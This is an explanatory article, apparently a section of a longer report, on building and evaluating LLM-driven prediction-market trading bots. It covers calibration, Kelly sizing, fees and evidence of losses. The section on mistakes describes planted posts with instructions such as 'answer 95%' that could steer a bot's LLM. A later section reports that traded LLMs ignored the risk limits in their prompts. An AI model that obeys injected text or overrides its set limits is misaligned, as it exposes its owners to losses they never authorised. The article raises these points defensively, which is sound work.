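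Cheap models did much worse in *PolyBench*. Cheng and colleagues gave seven LLMs, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, market data and news from 6 to 12 February 2026, and collected 36,165 predictions on 5,097 markets that later settled. In the markets they didn't skip, the models picked the right side between 42.6% and 75.0% of the time, while their average stated confidence was between 81% and 87%. Trinity Large had the highest confidence, 87%, but was right only 42.7% of the time. A model that is right less than half the time can still make money if the contracts are cheap enough, but confidence that far from the results is badly calibrated. *PolyBench* does not use the Brier score, so its results can't be put on the same scale as the others. It also covers only one week and includes neither Claude nor the strongest GPT models.

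A forecaster can match experts without beating the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts on market questions, using data up to 11 August 2026. Participants see a market price that is ten days old when their forecasts are due, so Dominus calculated what someone would score by copying it. The scores below use ForecastBench's scale, on which 100 is perfect.

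| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own LLM runs, price hidden | 51.5 |
| The same LLMs, price shown | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Many of these are old or weak models, since the benchmark goes back to 2024. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better than the market, and each result is statistically significant on its own. Neither remains significant after correcting for the 527 tests, some of which would look significant by luck. The superforecasters' score is also based on only 57 market questions. When Eythorsson's article appeared in April, they still clearly led the nearest AI system, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale that has since shifted, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench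 Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still know something the market has missed. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tested for this in 370,972 ForecastBench forecasts from July 2024 to May 2026. It predicted outcomes from the market price alone, then from the price and an LLM's forecast together, and measured the improvement. Adding the LLM's forecast raised the typical probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%, and newer models did no better than older ones. Adding a superforecaster's forecast raised it by about 9%, but that figure comes from the only round with published human forecasts. Systems that did their own research did slightly better than plain LLMs, but Vaticinus, which builds forecasting systems itself, considers that result fragile.

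### Why a good forecast may give no edge

When the weather service publishes its outlook for June, traders who follow the weather buy "yes", and the price might rise from 35 to 40 cents. A bot that reads the outlook an hour later gets no information that the price doesn't already reflect. If it starts from the price and then adjusts for the outlook, it counts the same news twice.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that even a skilled bot can improve on the price in a busy, well-calibrated market by only 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points. Obscure markets may be no easier. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), an archive of 1.3 million markets, shows that prices were more accurate where spreads were wide, which it attributes to specialists doing much of the trading there. A bot that looks for neglected contracts may therefore be trading against the few people who know the subject well.

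The bot's trades are also subject to a selection effect. The bot trades when its estimate differs from the price, and either could be wrong. If prices are usually about right, most of the differences come from the bot's mistakes.

Suppose the bot looks at 1,000 contracts, each priced at 41 cents. The true chance of "yes" is 40% for 900 of them, 50% for another 50, and 30% for the remaining 50. The bot's estimate is exactly right 60% of the time, 10 percentage points too high 20% of the time, and 10 points too low 20% of the time. It buys "yes" whenever its estimate is at least 50%.

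The bot buys 40 of the 50 underpriced contracts. It also buys 180 of the 900 contracts whose true chance is 40%, because it overestimated those 180. On average, the 220 contracts are worth (40 × 50 + 180 × 40) / 220 = 41.8 cents. The bot's estimates imply a gain of more than 9 cents on each, but the average gain is 0.8 cents, so a fee of one cent per contract would turn the profit into a loss.

The Brier score would barely show this. Over all 1,000 contracts, the bot's expected score is 0.243, compared with 0.240 for answering 40% every time. The bot's errors also cancel out over the full set. But in 190 of the 220 contracts it bought, its estimate was 10 points too high.

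If the market's errors and the bot's errors are independent and bell-shaped, with standard deviations s and e respectively, the real gap is on average the apparent gap multiplied by s² / (s² + e²). With s at 3 points and e at 6, the fraction is 9/45, or one fifth, so an apparent gap of 10 points corresponds to an average real gap of 2. The builder could program the bot to shrink every gap this way, but would first have to know how large both kinds of error are, which takes many settled contracts.

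The results in *PolyBench* are consistent with this effect. Cheng and colleagues told the LLMs to propose a "value bet" when their evidence pointed to a probability far from the market's. In simulated trading, these bets lost money for five of the seven models. Selection is a likely reason, although the simulation also included the cost of buying when few contracts were on offer.

Trading only on very large gaps would solve the problem in the example, where the bot is never wrong by more than 10 points. Real bots can be wrong by much more, and one that finds a 50-point gap may well have misread the contract or relied on a false report.

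### Mistakes that look like opportunities

Eythorsson's bot reads Reddit and Twitter, where anyone can post. Someone who holds "yes" contracts on a wet June could publish an invented storm warning, wait for bots to raise their estimates, and sell to them at the higher price. Cheng and colleagues require the LLM to justify any confidence above 60% with quotes from the news it received. This makes it harder for the LLM to invent reasons, but doesn't protect against an invented article, which the LLM can quote too. A post could also include an instruction such as "answer 95%", which the LLM might follow. Requiring a second source helps only if the bot can tell an independent report from a copy of the first.

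A bot that misreads rules or facts can produce equally large gaps by accident. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes bots that treated open questions as already settled and gave near-certain answers. Nostreambot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mix-up of units, while the winner of the spring tournament averaged about 19 points per question. In the rain contract, a bot might read "4 inches so far" as 4 millimetres and conclude that the total could not reach 100 millimetres, when the airport had already passed it. Many successful tournament bots limit the damage by capping their forecasts, for example at 5% and 95%. That helps less in trading, because a bot that wrongly estimates a 95% chance will still buy at 41 cents.

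The market price can also leak into the forecast. Leaving it out of the prompt isn't enough, because news articles quote Polymarket's odds and a web search may find the market's own page. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used filters against such leaks. When the models could see the price, all of them, from a small untrained one to Claude Opus 4.5, moved towards the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it. A builder who overlooks a leak will see excellent Brier scores and mistake the market's skill for the bot's. A bot anchored to the price will also share the market's overreactions. According to Good Judgment, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards an end to the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rises, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right.

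A backtest can also be unreliable if the LLM learned the outcomes in training. Datori's most promising result came from contracts on how many large earthquakes would occur. The method looked sound. The world has about 12 to 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more a year, so if they strike independently, the chance of at least one in a given month is 63% to 71%. In 53 trials, Claude's forecasts scored 0.014 Brier points better than the market price. But all 25 earthquake markets in the database had settled in 2025, within the period covered by Claude's training data, and the advantage shrank and then reversed for later dates. Datori concluded that most of the advantage came from contamination.

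Telling the LLM to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked LLMs to pretend not to know the outcomes. *Hindcast* (2026) replays old markets with an information cutoff on the day before each one closed, which keeps later news out of the searches. The LLM's training must also have ended before the outcome became known. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 tests of trading agents and found that only 50 reported keeping earlier and later data properly apart. Datori's own remedy is to collect new earthquake markets that settle in 2026 or later and see whether Claude still beats the market price. For now, the project lists its status as research, with no confirmed edge.

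## How the bot sizes bets, places orders and limits losses

If the bot estimates a 50% chance of a wet June and the contract costs about 40 cents, it has a reason to buy but still has to decide how much to stake. Staking everything would empty the account the first time June turned out dry. Staking $10 every time is safer, but it ignores the size of the gap between the bot's estimate and the price. Eythorsson and datori both size bets with the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956.

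### Deriving the Kelly stake

Suppose a contract costs c dollars, fees included, and the event has probability p. The bot has W dollars and stakes a fraction f of them, which buys fW/c contracts. If the event happens, each contract pays $1 and the bot ends up with W(1 − f + f/c). Otherwise it has W(1 − f) left.

Each bet multiplies the bot's money by one of these two factors, so the result of a long series of bets is a product. A product grows fastest when the average logarithm of its factors is highest. The bot should therefore choose the f that maximises

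G(f) = p ln(1 − f + f/c) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

At the maximum the slope is zero, which means that p(1 − c)/(c + f(1 − c)) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = (p − c)/(1 − c).

The numerator is the edge, and the denominator is the profit on a winning contract. If p is below c, the fraction is negative and the bot should not buy "yes". *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) derives the same formula from the version gamblers use for betting odds.

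With c = 0.40 and an estimate of 0.50, the stake is 0.10/0.60, or 16.7% of the money. A bot with $1,000 stakes $167 and has $1,250 afterward if June is wet or $833 if it is dry. If the estimate is right, the average log growth is 0.5 ln(1.25) + 0.5 ln(0.833), or about +0.020 per bet. After 100 such bets, a typical account would be almost eight times its starting size.

If the true chance is 45%, each contract is still worth 5 cents more than it costs, but growth is about zero because the bot bets too much. The Kelly stake for a 45% chance is only 8.3%. If the true chance is 40%, the price was correct, growth is about −0.020 per bet, and 100 bets shrink a typical account to 13% of its starting size.

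These three results follow from a general rule. If the bot's estimate is q and it stakes the full Kelly fraction, a win multiplies the money by q/c and a loss multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − c), so the average log growth equals D(p, c) − D(p, q). Here D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probability q is from the truth p. The account grows only if the bot's estimate is closer to the truth than the price is. Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, uses the same measure to study how misjudged probabilities and wrong stakes change the growth rate. Since most LLM forecasts are less accurate than the market price, a bot that stakes the full Kelly fraction on them will usually lose money.

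### Why practitioners stake less than Kelly

The table shows the average log growth per bet for four stakes, when the price is 40 cents and the bot's estimate is 50%.

| Stake | True chance 50% | True chance 45% | True chance 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter Kelly (4.2%) | +0.009 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| Half Kelly (8.3%) | +0.015 | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| Full Kelly (16.7%) | +0.020 | 0.000 | −0.020 |
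| Twice Kelly (33.3%) | 0.000 | −0.041 | −0.081 |

Half Kelly gives up only a quarter of the growth when the estimate is right, and the account still grows when the true chance is 45%. It also makes the account's swings smaller. Four losses in a row, which happen one time in 16 at even chances, cost 52% of the account at full Kelly and 29% at half. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (2024) reports that critics have called the full stake too aggressive, though others find it too conservative.

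The choice of fraction also assumes a level of accuracy for the bot relative to the market. If the bot's errors are typically twice as large as the market's, an apparent gap of 10 points corresponds to an average real gap of 2, as in the earlier calculation. The best stake is then one fifth of Kelly, because f is proportional to the gap. Half Kelly is right if the bot's errors are as large as the market's, and quarter Kelly if they are about 1.7 times as large. Datori's bot uses half Kelly by default, which looks optimistic because Claude's forecasts were clearly worse than the market price in datori's tests.

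*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes Raven-Agent, a Polymarket bot that stakes a quarter of the Kelly fraction because its probabilities are only estimates. That stake can still be large. On 20 March 2026, the bot analysed a contract on whether crude oil would reach a settlement price of $100 by the end of the month. "No" cost 34.6 cents, and the bot estimated its probability at 82%. The full Kelly stake was 72.5% of the account and the quarter stake 18.1%, or $1,812 of $10,000. The bot's log for that day recorded limited news evidence and only medium confidence. The 47-point gap between the bot's estimate and the market price is at least as likely to come from a mistake by the bot as from a mistake by the market.

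Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when a bot bets more on bigger gaps without first filtering out bad forecasts. They replayed 58 of the bot's trades under different rules. Betting a flat $10 on each trade lost 10.7% of the money staked. Dividing the same $580 in proportion to the apparent edge lost 55.5%, because the widest gaps were often the bot's worst errors. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than always answering 50%.

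The bot's full set of rules rejects trades with stale prices, low confidence, thin markets or too much money in one event. On the 42 trades that passed, quarter-Kelly stakes returned 15.9%, while flat stakes lost 4.7%. The result is encouraging for Kelly sizing, but the sample is small and comes from the builders' own archive, and they valued unsettled contracts at market prices.

### Several bets on related events

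The formula covers one bet at a time. Suppose the bot also finds a contract on whether the Bow River, which runs through Calgary, will pass a certain level in June. It also costs 40 cents, and the bot again estimates a 50% chance. If the two events were independent, the best stakes would be about 16.1% each, slightly less than the 16.7% for a single bet. But if the rain and river contracts always won or lost together, staking 16.7% on each would amount to a single stake of 33.3%. As the last row of the table shows, the account would then stop growing even if both estimates were right. In that case, the bot should stake 8.3% on each contract.

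Raven-Agent caps the total money in contracts on the same event. The cap covers two contracts on different oil prices, but it might not cover the rain and river contracts together if the exchange lists them as separate events, so the builder has to group such contracts by cause. The forecasts can also share an error when the outcomes are only loosely related. For example, the LLM might misread one seasonal outlook and raise its estimates for a dozen contracts.

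The formula also assumes that the money from one bet is back before the next. But a rain contract bought in late May ties up money for about 35 days, so Raven-Agent ranks contracts by expected return per month, (p/c − 1) × 30/T, where T is the number of days to settlement. At 41 cents and an estimate of 50%, the rain contract scores 19% a month. A contract at 60 cents, with an estimate of 63% and five days to go, scores 30%, so it ranks higher. The score leaves out trading costs, which can consume most of a 3-cent gap between estimate and price.

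### Placing the order

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people are offering to buy and sell. Suppose the book for the rain contract has 100 "yes" contracts for sale at 41 cents and another 200 at 42, and the highest bid is 38. The bot is set to buy 300.

The bot can accept the offers already in the book, which exchanges call "taking". The order fills immediately, but at an average price of 41.7 cents, because it needs more than the first 100 contracts. Alternatively, the bot can bid 39 cents and wait for a seller, which exchanges call "making". This is cheaper, but the order may not fill.

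Both exchanges charge takers a fee of rate × price × (1 − price) per contract, which is highest at 50 cents. The table gives the fees at 40 cents. The rates for Polymarket's international exchange come from Polymarket and applied until 20 November 2026, the date it had announced for new taker fees and rebates. Kalshi's rates come from the website 0xinsider, which cites Kalshi's schedule of 5 February 2026.

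| Contract | Taker fee | Maker fee |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, geopolitics | none | none |
| Polymarket, politics | 0.96 cents | none |
| Polymarket, weather or economics | 1.20 cents | none |
| Polymarket, crypto | 1.68 cents | none |
| Kalshi, standard rate | 1.68 cents | 0.42 cents where charged |

Kalshi rounds its fees up to a whole cent, so a bot that buys one contract at a time pays 2 cents instead of 1.68. InGame (2026), a trade publication, reported that in late August Kalshi still charged 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract, and that traders who sell before settlement pay a second fee. Polymarket's licensed US exchange has its own, much lower fees. In April 2026, its *Trading Fee Schedule* set the taker fee at 0.10% of the purchase price, or about 0.04 cents on the contract with the 1.68-cent Kalshi fee, with a minimum of 0.1 cents per trade.

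It is safer for the program to look up the fee for each market before each trade than to have these fees written into it, because they vary by contract and change often. Kalshi charges half its standard rate on stock-index contracts and nothing on a few others, according to the website Oddpool. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* that in August 2026 Kalshi began charging makers on parlays, which are combined bets that pay only if every part comes true. Polymarket charged nothing for most of its history and introduced fees by category on 30 March 2026, according to River Markets, a company that sells order routing. Eythorsson built his platform in March or early April, so the new fees may have arrived during the build or just after it.

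A change in fees can suddenly make a strategy unprofitable. In January 2026, Polymarket introduced its first taker fee on 15-minute crypto contracts, where fast bots were profiting from prices that lagged behind other exchanges. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* reported a fee of up to 3.15% of a 50-cent contract, more than those bots' typical margin.

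### What remains of a 3-cent edge

Suppose the true chance of a wet June is 42.5%. The midpoint between the bid of 38 cents and the asking price of 41 cents is 39.5 cents, so the contract seems to be 3 cents too cheap. But if the bot buys at 41 cents and holds the contract until it settles, its expected profit is only 1.5 cents, before any fees.

| Cents per contract | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
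| Gap between true chance and midpoint | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Half the spread | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Taker fee | −1.21 | −1.69 |
| **Left over** | **0.29** | **−0.19** |

On Kalshi the trade loses money on average, even though the bot's forecast is perfect. On Polymarket the bot keeps a tenth of the gap, but only on the first 100 contracts. If it buys all 300, the higher average price costs another 0.67 cents per contract, and this trade loses money too.

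Mistakes about cost also distort the stake. If the bot puts the midpoint of 39.5 cents into the Kelly formula, it stakes 5% of its money. If it uses the full cost on Polymarket, 42.2 cents including the spread and the fee, it stakes 0.5%. Leaving out the spread and the fee would make it bet ten times too much on a trade that is barely worth making.

A resting bid at 39 cents avoids half the spread and, on Polymarket, the fee. If it fills while the true chance is 42.5%, the average gain is 3.5 cents. But other traders decide when it fills. If a drier forecast cuts the chance to 33%, a trader who reads it quickly can sell to the bot at 39 cents before the bot withdraws its bid, and the bot then loses 6 cents on average. If a third of its purchases happen this way, the average gain falls from 3.5 cents to 0.33. So resting orders suit a bot that can react to news within seconds, and one that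 waits for an LLM may be too slow.

Orders can also fill only in part. If the bot gets 100 of the 300 contracts it ordered, the order for the other 200 may still be open, and a later run of the program could count only the 100 and order 200 more. The program therefore has to count open orders as money already spent. Raven-Agent avoids the problem with "fill-or-kill" orders, which the exchange either fills completely at once or cancels. But a bot that uses them pays the taker fee and misses trades when too few contracts are on offer.

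### Choosing between exchanges

Eythorsson's platform chooses the exchange for each order. The simplest method is to compare the cost including fees. If the asking price is 41 cents on Polymarket and 40 on Kalshi, fees bring the totals to 42.2 and 41.7 cents, so Kalshi is cheaper despite its higher fee. The bot also needs enough money on the exchange it chooses. A bot that splits $1,000 evenly between the two can't place a $600 order on either.

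But a lower price may belong to a different contract. One exchange might use the rain gauge at the airport and the other an average for the whole city. Even a single contract can be unclear. Traders bet over $59 million on whether Polymarket's US platform would launch during 2025. That November, Polymarket opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether this counted as going "live". Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that the question went to a blockchain vote. A bot that reads only titles and prices cannot foresee such a dispute.

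This matters most when a bot buys opposite sides on two exchanges to lock in a profit. Suppose "yes" costs 41 cents on Polymarket and "no" costs 56 cents on Kalshi. Together they cost 97 cents and seem certain to pay a dollar. Fees of 1.21 and 1.72 cents reduce the 3-cent profit to 0.07 cents. If the airport's total then falls short while the city's average passes 100 millimetres, both contracts lose and the bot loses 99.93 cents. Both contracts could also win, but the profit is not guaranteed. It is also not guaranteed if only one of the two orders fills, because the bot is then left with an unintended ordinary bet.

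### Limits that should sit outside the LLM

An LLM may ignore a prompt that tells it never to risk more than 5% on one market. In *Prediction Arena*, a test cited by Wang and colleagues, six LLMs each traded a $10,000 account on Kalshi for 57 days and frequently ignored the risk advice in their prompts. The only controls that worked were in the surrounding code, which capped each market at 15% of the account and checked that the model could pay for its orders.

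It is safer for the LLM to return only a probability and for ordinary code to calculate the stake, check it against fixed limits and place the order. An LLM that misreads a contract or follows an instruction hidden in a Reddit post can still cause a bad trade, but not one larger than the code allows.

The most useful of these limits is a cap per market. Datori's bot allows at most $50 in one position and $500 in total. With $500 in the account and half-Kelly stakes, the crude oil estimate described above would lead to a bet of $181, which the cap would cut to $50. Unlike any version of the Kelly formula, the cap doesn't depend on the bot's probability estimate, so it limits the loss even when that estimate is completely wrong.

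A daily loss limit protects against many small mistakes. The program records the account's value each morning and refuses new orders once it has fallen by, say, 5%. A bot that loses 2% every day would never reach that limit, but would lose 35% in three weeks. Raven-Agent measures the fall from the account's highest value and stops opening positions when that fall exceeds a threshold. Both methods need a value for contracts that have not settled. Using the current bid is cautious, but in a thin market one withdrawn bid can trigger a needless halt, though this does little harm compared with failing to stop.

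The bot also needs a way to stop trading without calling the LLM. The LLM may be slow or unavailable, and it shouldn't decide whether to continue if false news has misled it. Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* that TradingAgents, a popular open-source system, took more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. The stop must also cancel resting orders, because the exchange can fill them after the bot has shut down. Datori provides a command that stops live trading, but someone has to be there to type it.

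Builders disagree about whether a stop should also sell what the bot owns. Raven-Agent closes any position that has lost more than a set share of its cost. Wang and Saxena recommend halting without selling, because automatic sales deepened the crashes in their market simulation. Selling is also less necessary with event contracts, because the bot can't lose more than it paid and the cap limits that amount at purchase. A stop-loss offers little protection anyway when one announcement drops the price from 40 cents to 2, since there may be no buyers at the prices in between.

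All these limits depend on correct records. If a lost confirmation leads the bot to buy 200 contracts but record only 100, a cap based on that record will let it buy too many. The regular comparison with the exchange's records should therefore cover cash and open orders as well as positions, and the limits should use the exchange's figures.

### What published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena looked for controls like these in academic research on LLM trading agents. They started with 127 papers and kept 15 that described a complete agent in enough detail. Two experts rated each design with a checklist, giving a zero when the paper showed no evidence of a control. None of the 15 papers describes hard position limits or a way to halt trading without waiting for the LLM, but one design, TradingGroup, has stop-loss thresholds that the user can set.

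They also examined the code of the seven systems that had released it. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or a limit on total losses outside the LLM. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the LLM fills in when it writes its report. FinAgent's code includes a stop-loss strategy, but the program never calls it. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code has neither.

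Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much of the code review, in three runs per system. It was given the experts' ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its own. But the three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and a separate automatic search checked the code paths for orders and risk limits. The finding about the missing limits is also fairly easy to verify, since anyone can search the same code.

The missing limits are less alarming in research prototypes than in a working bot. None of the seven releases can send an order to an exchange, so none can lose money as published. The danger is that someone will connect one to a real account, assuming that the code includes the risk controls described in the paper. This has probably happened, since TradingAgents alone had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow.

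These are academic designs, mostly for trading stocks, and Eythorsson's platform is not among them. Small projects can keep their limits in ordinary code, as Datori's bot and Raven-Agent do, and a cap takes only a few lines. Eythorsson writes that his platform manages risk across its open positions, but he does not report what the limits are or whether the LLM can override them.

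## Whether such bots make money

Eythorsson published no trading results, so the evidence has to come from other LLM bots and Polymarket's public ledger. In the larger tests, LLM bots lost money or showed no sign of skill. Some bots earn large sums on Polymarket, but most of these appear to be fast programs that post prices or react to other exchanges, which hardly requires an LLM that reads the news.

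### Six LLMs with $10,000 each

The most direct test is *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the Kalshi trial in which LLMs often ignored the risk advice in their prompts. Six models each traded with $10,000 of real money from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and all six lost money. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its own positions and its recent wins and losses. It could search the web and keep notes before deciding whether to trade. All six used the same prompt, and nobody overrode their decisions.

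| Model | Trades | Bets won at settlement | Return by 14 February | Return by 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −7.2% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | 51.9% | −4.4% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −11.9% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −7.2% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −25.3% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −26.8% | −30.8% |

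These returns value open positions at the current bid, a strict method that explains little of the losses. Even for an account held entirely in 50-cent contracts with a 4-cent spread, using the midpoint would raise the value by only about 4%.

Trading costs probably did more harm. The models could only accept prices already on offer, and they closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement. Buying at 50 cents and selling at 48 loses 2 cents to the spread and about 3.5 cents to Kalshi's fees on the two trades, together 11% of the purchase price. Zhang and colleagues found that positions sold early generally did worse than those held to the end, and that models that did more research didn't earn more.

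On Kalshi, the models could trade only contracts from 29 series that the researchers had picked, such as inflation, share indices, snowfall in Washington and the daily high in New York, which gave every model the same opportunities. But between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather, probably because daily temperature contracts settle so often. So the test mostly measured how well an LLM with web search can predict temperatures when competing with traders who may run proper weather models. A bot that picks its own markets could do better.

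Grok 4.20's account shows how a short trading record can mislead. The model was right about weather and financial contracts for 17 days in a row, and on 6 February the account held $11,555, a gain of 15.5%. Five days later, several related positions settled against it at once, and the account fell 9% in under six hours. By March it was down a fifth from its starting balance.

Each model had only one trading run, so the ranking means little. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran LLM agents on past stock prices and found that two runs of the same model, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.2 finished closer together than that. The six losses are better evidence than the ranking, although they are not independent, because the models mostly traded the same weather contracts.

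### The Polymarket results and the three-day trial

From 9 February, the same six models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for markets. By 9 March they had lost an average of 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks.

The 22.6% loss given for Kalshi over the four weeks does not fit the other reported figures. The average Kalshi account was down 13.8% on 14 February and 24% on 9 March. A 22.6% loss over the four weeks would mean that it was down less than 2% on 9 February and then lost about 12% in five days. Claude Opus 4.5's worst daily loss in that stretch was only 2.64%. The 22.6% probably covers a longer period. Between 14 February and 9 March the average Kalshi account lost about 12%, so Polymarket still did better, but by a smaller margin.

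Some of that margin comes from trading less. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades on Polymarket, and its return of zero improves the average. The other five models made 481 trades, compared with 2,916 by all six on Kalshi over twice the time. Polymarket also charged almost no fees until 30 March. The researchers could not tell whether the models had chosen better markets or got better prices. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket but still lost 1.85%. It made only 18 trades, so that win rate means it won either five of seven settled bets or ten of 14.

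Four newer models traded simulated money from 6 to 9 March. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%. Claude Opus 4.6 was probably the best Claude model available to Eythorsson that month. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% from five trades, GLM-5 lost 4.09%, Claude Opus 4.6 roughly broke even and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not trade.

None of this is usable evidence of whether such bots make money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that chance alone can produce differences of 5% in three days. Simulated orders also fill every time, whereas the exchanges often rejected the live models' orders because nobody was offering contracts at the requested price. The researchers planned a live round of at least 30 days for the newer models, but no results from it have turned up.

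### Other LLM traders

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers much larger groups of trading agents, though they traded cryptocurrencies rather than event contracts. In February and March 2026, users funded 3,505 accounts with real money, and a copy of the LLM Qwen3-235B traded 12 small tokens in each account for 21 days. From June to August, a successor system ran agents that users had set up themselves, mostly trading simulated $10,000 accounts at live prices. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. The second group lost money and did worse than a benchmark of ordinary retail traders.

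Reading the news may help trading bots less than their builders expect. In Wang's stock tests, the agents bought the shares with the most positive headlines, but they earned just as much after Wang removed the headlines. Their returns came from the general movement of the market (beta), not from picking the right shares.

The most favourable figures come from Valory, a company that sells such an agent. Its agent, Polystrat, trades on Polymarket for its owner. In BitcoinEthereumNews' *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, a repost of a CoinDesk article from 15 March 2026, Valory's David Minarsch says that over 37% of Polystrat agents were in profit after about a month, more than double the share for people. Even by Valory's count, most of the agents were not in profit. The figure for people also looks too low, since larger studies found that about 69% of wallets lost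 money, which leaves up to 31% with a profit.

Valory also reports a return of 376% on a single trade. Any contract bought for 21 cents returns that much if it wins, so the figure doesn't show how the other 4,200 trades performed. Minarsch concedes that asking a standard model about a market usually gives results "no better than a coin-flip", and credits Valory's added software with improving on that.

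Raven-Agent made a profit in the replay of its past trades. This is weak evidence that its forecasts were good, because Wang and colleagues varied only the trading rules and did not measure how much the forecasts contributed.

These tests quickly became dated. The six models tested on Kalshi date from 2025 or the first weeks of 2026, and by July the best forecasting systems had caught up with superforecasters. A bot built in December 2026 would start from better forecasts, but it would also face traders with access to the same models.

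### How many of Polymarket's traders are bots

To show that bots already dominate, Eythorsson says that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are bots and that algorithms handle an estimated 70% to 80% of spot currency trading. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026), published on the trade site Finance Magnates on 16 March, contains both figures and may well be his source. Chepkova attributes the Polymarket figure to "a simple review" of the exchange's public leaderboard, without saying who did the review or how they recognised a bot.

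The other figure, that AI agents run more than 30% of wallets, comes from the CoinDesk interview with Minarsch. CoinDesk credits the analytics platform LayerHub but does not explain how the figure was calculated. Eythorsson reverses the attribution in the text that Advisor Perspectives reprinted, writing that LayerHub relied on CoinDesk's data.

Taken literally, the claim is hard to believe. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses a dataset of 2.48 million wallets that had traded by the end of March. Thirty percent of those would be about 740,000 AI agents. LayerHub may have counted only recently active wallets, or counted every automated wallet as an AI agent.

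Counts with a published method give much lower shares. Joshua Della Vedova, a finance researcher at the University of San Diego, classes a wallet as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it trades, or makes 1,000 in total. Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, applied this definition to the roughly two million wallets active since the start of 2025. Their analysis for Bloomberg is dated 29 April, the day Eythorsson's article was syndicated. The bots made up 5% of wallets and 75% of trading volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*.

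Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting a wallet as a machine if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Between September 2025 and mid-August 2026, 12,685 of 2.35 million wallets (about 0.5%) met this test. They made 63% of all trades and moved 28% of the money.

Both tests miss slow bots. The busiest LLM in *Prediction Arena* made about 16 trades a day on Kalshi, and none of the six made 1,000 in total. A Polymarket wallet that traded as little would be classified as human, and Eythorsson's bot might be too. The real share of LLM bots is unknown. It could be well above 0.5%, but nobody has published evidence that it is close to 30%.

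The bots these tests catch seem to rely on fast arithmetic. Bitquery lists the ten machine-run accounts that paid the most in fees, all of which typically waited five seconds or less between trades. One, called swistony, made 5.7 million trades in 188,000 markets. Machines account for 55% of the money in markets within 15 minutes of settlement, but only 16% in those with more than a week to go. An LLM that needs minutes to make a decision could not place such orders one by one, but it could have written the program or could adjust the settings once an hour, and neither would appear in the ledger. So it is still impossible to tell from the wallet data how many bots rely on Claude or GPT for their judgement.

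Eythorsson's forecast that prediction markets will be almost entirely machine against machine by spring 2027 looks too early. In August, the traders Bitquery classed as machines did 30.8% of the trading by value, up from about 16% the previous September. They were on at least one side of 48.6% of the money traded, so they were on both sides of about 13% (2 × 30.8 − 48.6). Counting slow bots too would raise that share, but probably not to nearly the whole market.

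### Arbitrage and speed trading

Arbitrage means buying a set of contracts that costs less than it is certain to pay. Suppose a rush of selling on Polymarket cuts the price of "no" in the Calgary rain contract to 55 cents while "yes" still costs 41. A bot that buys both pays 96 cents and will collect a dollar whether June is wet or dry. Because the two contracts are on the same exchange and follow the same rules, they cannot both lose, as contracts on two exchanges can. Fees at the weather rate come to 2.45 cents, which leaves a profit of 1.55 cents per pair.

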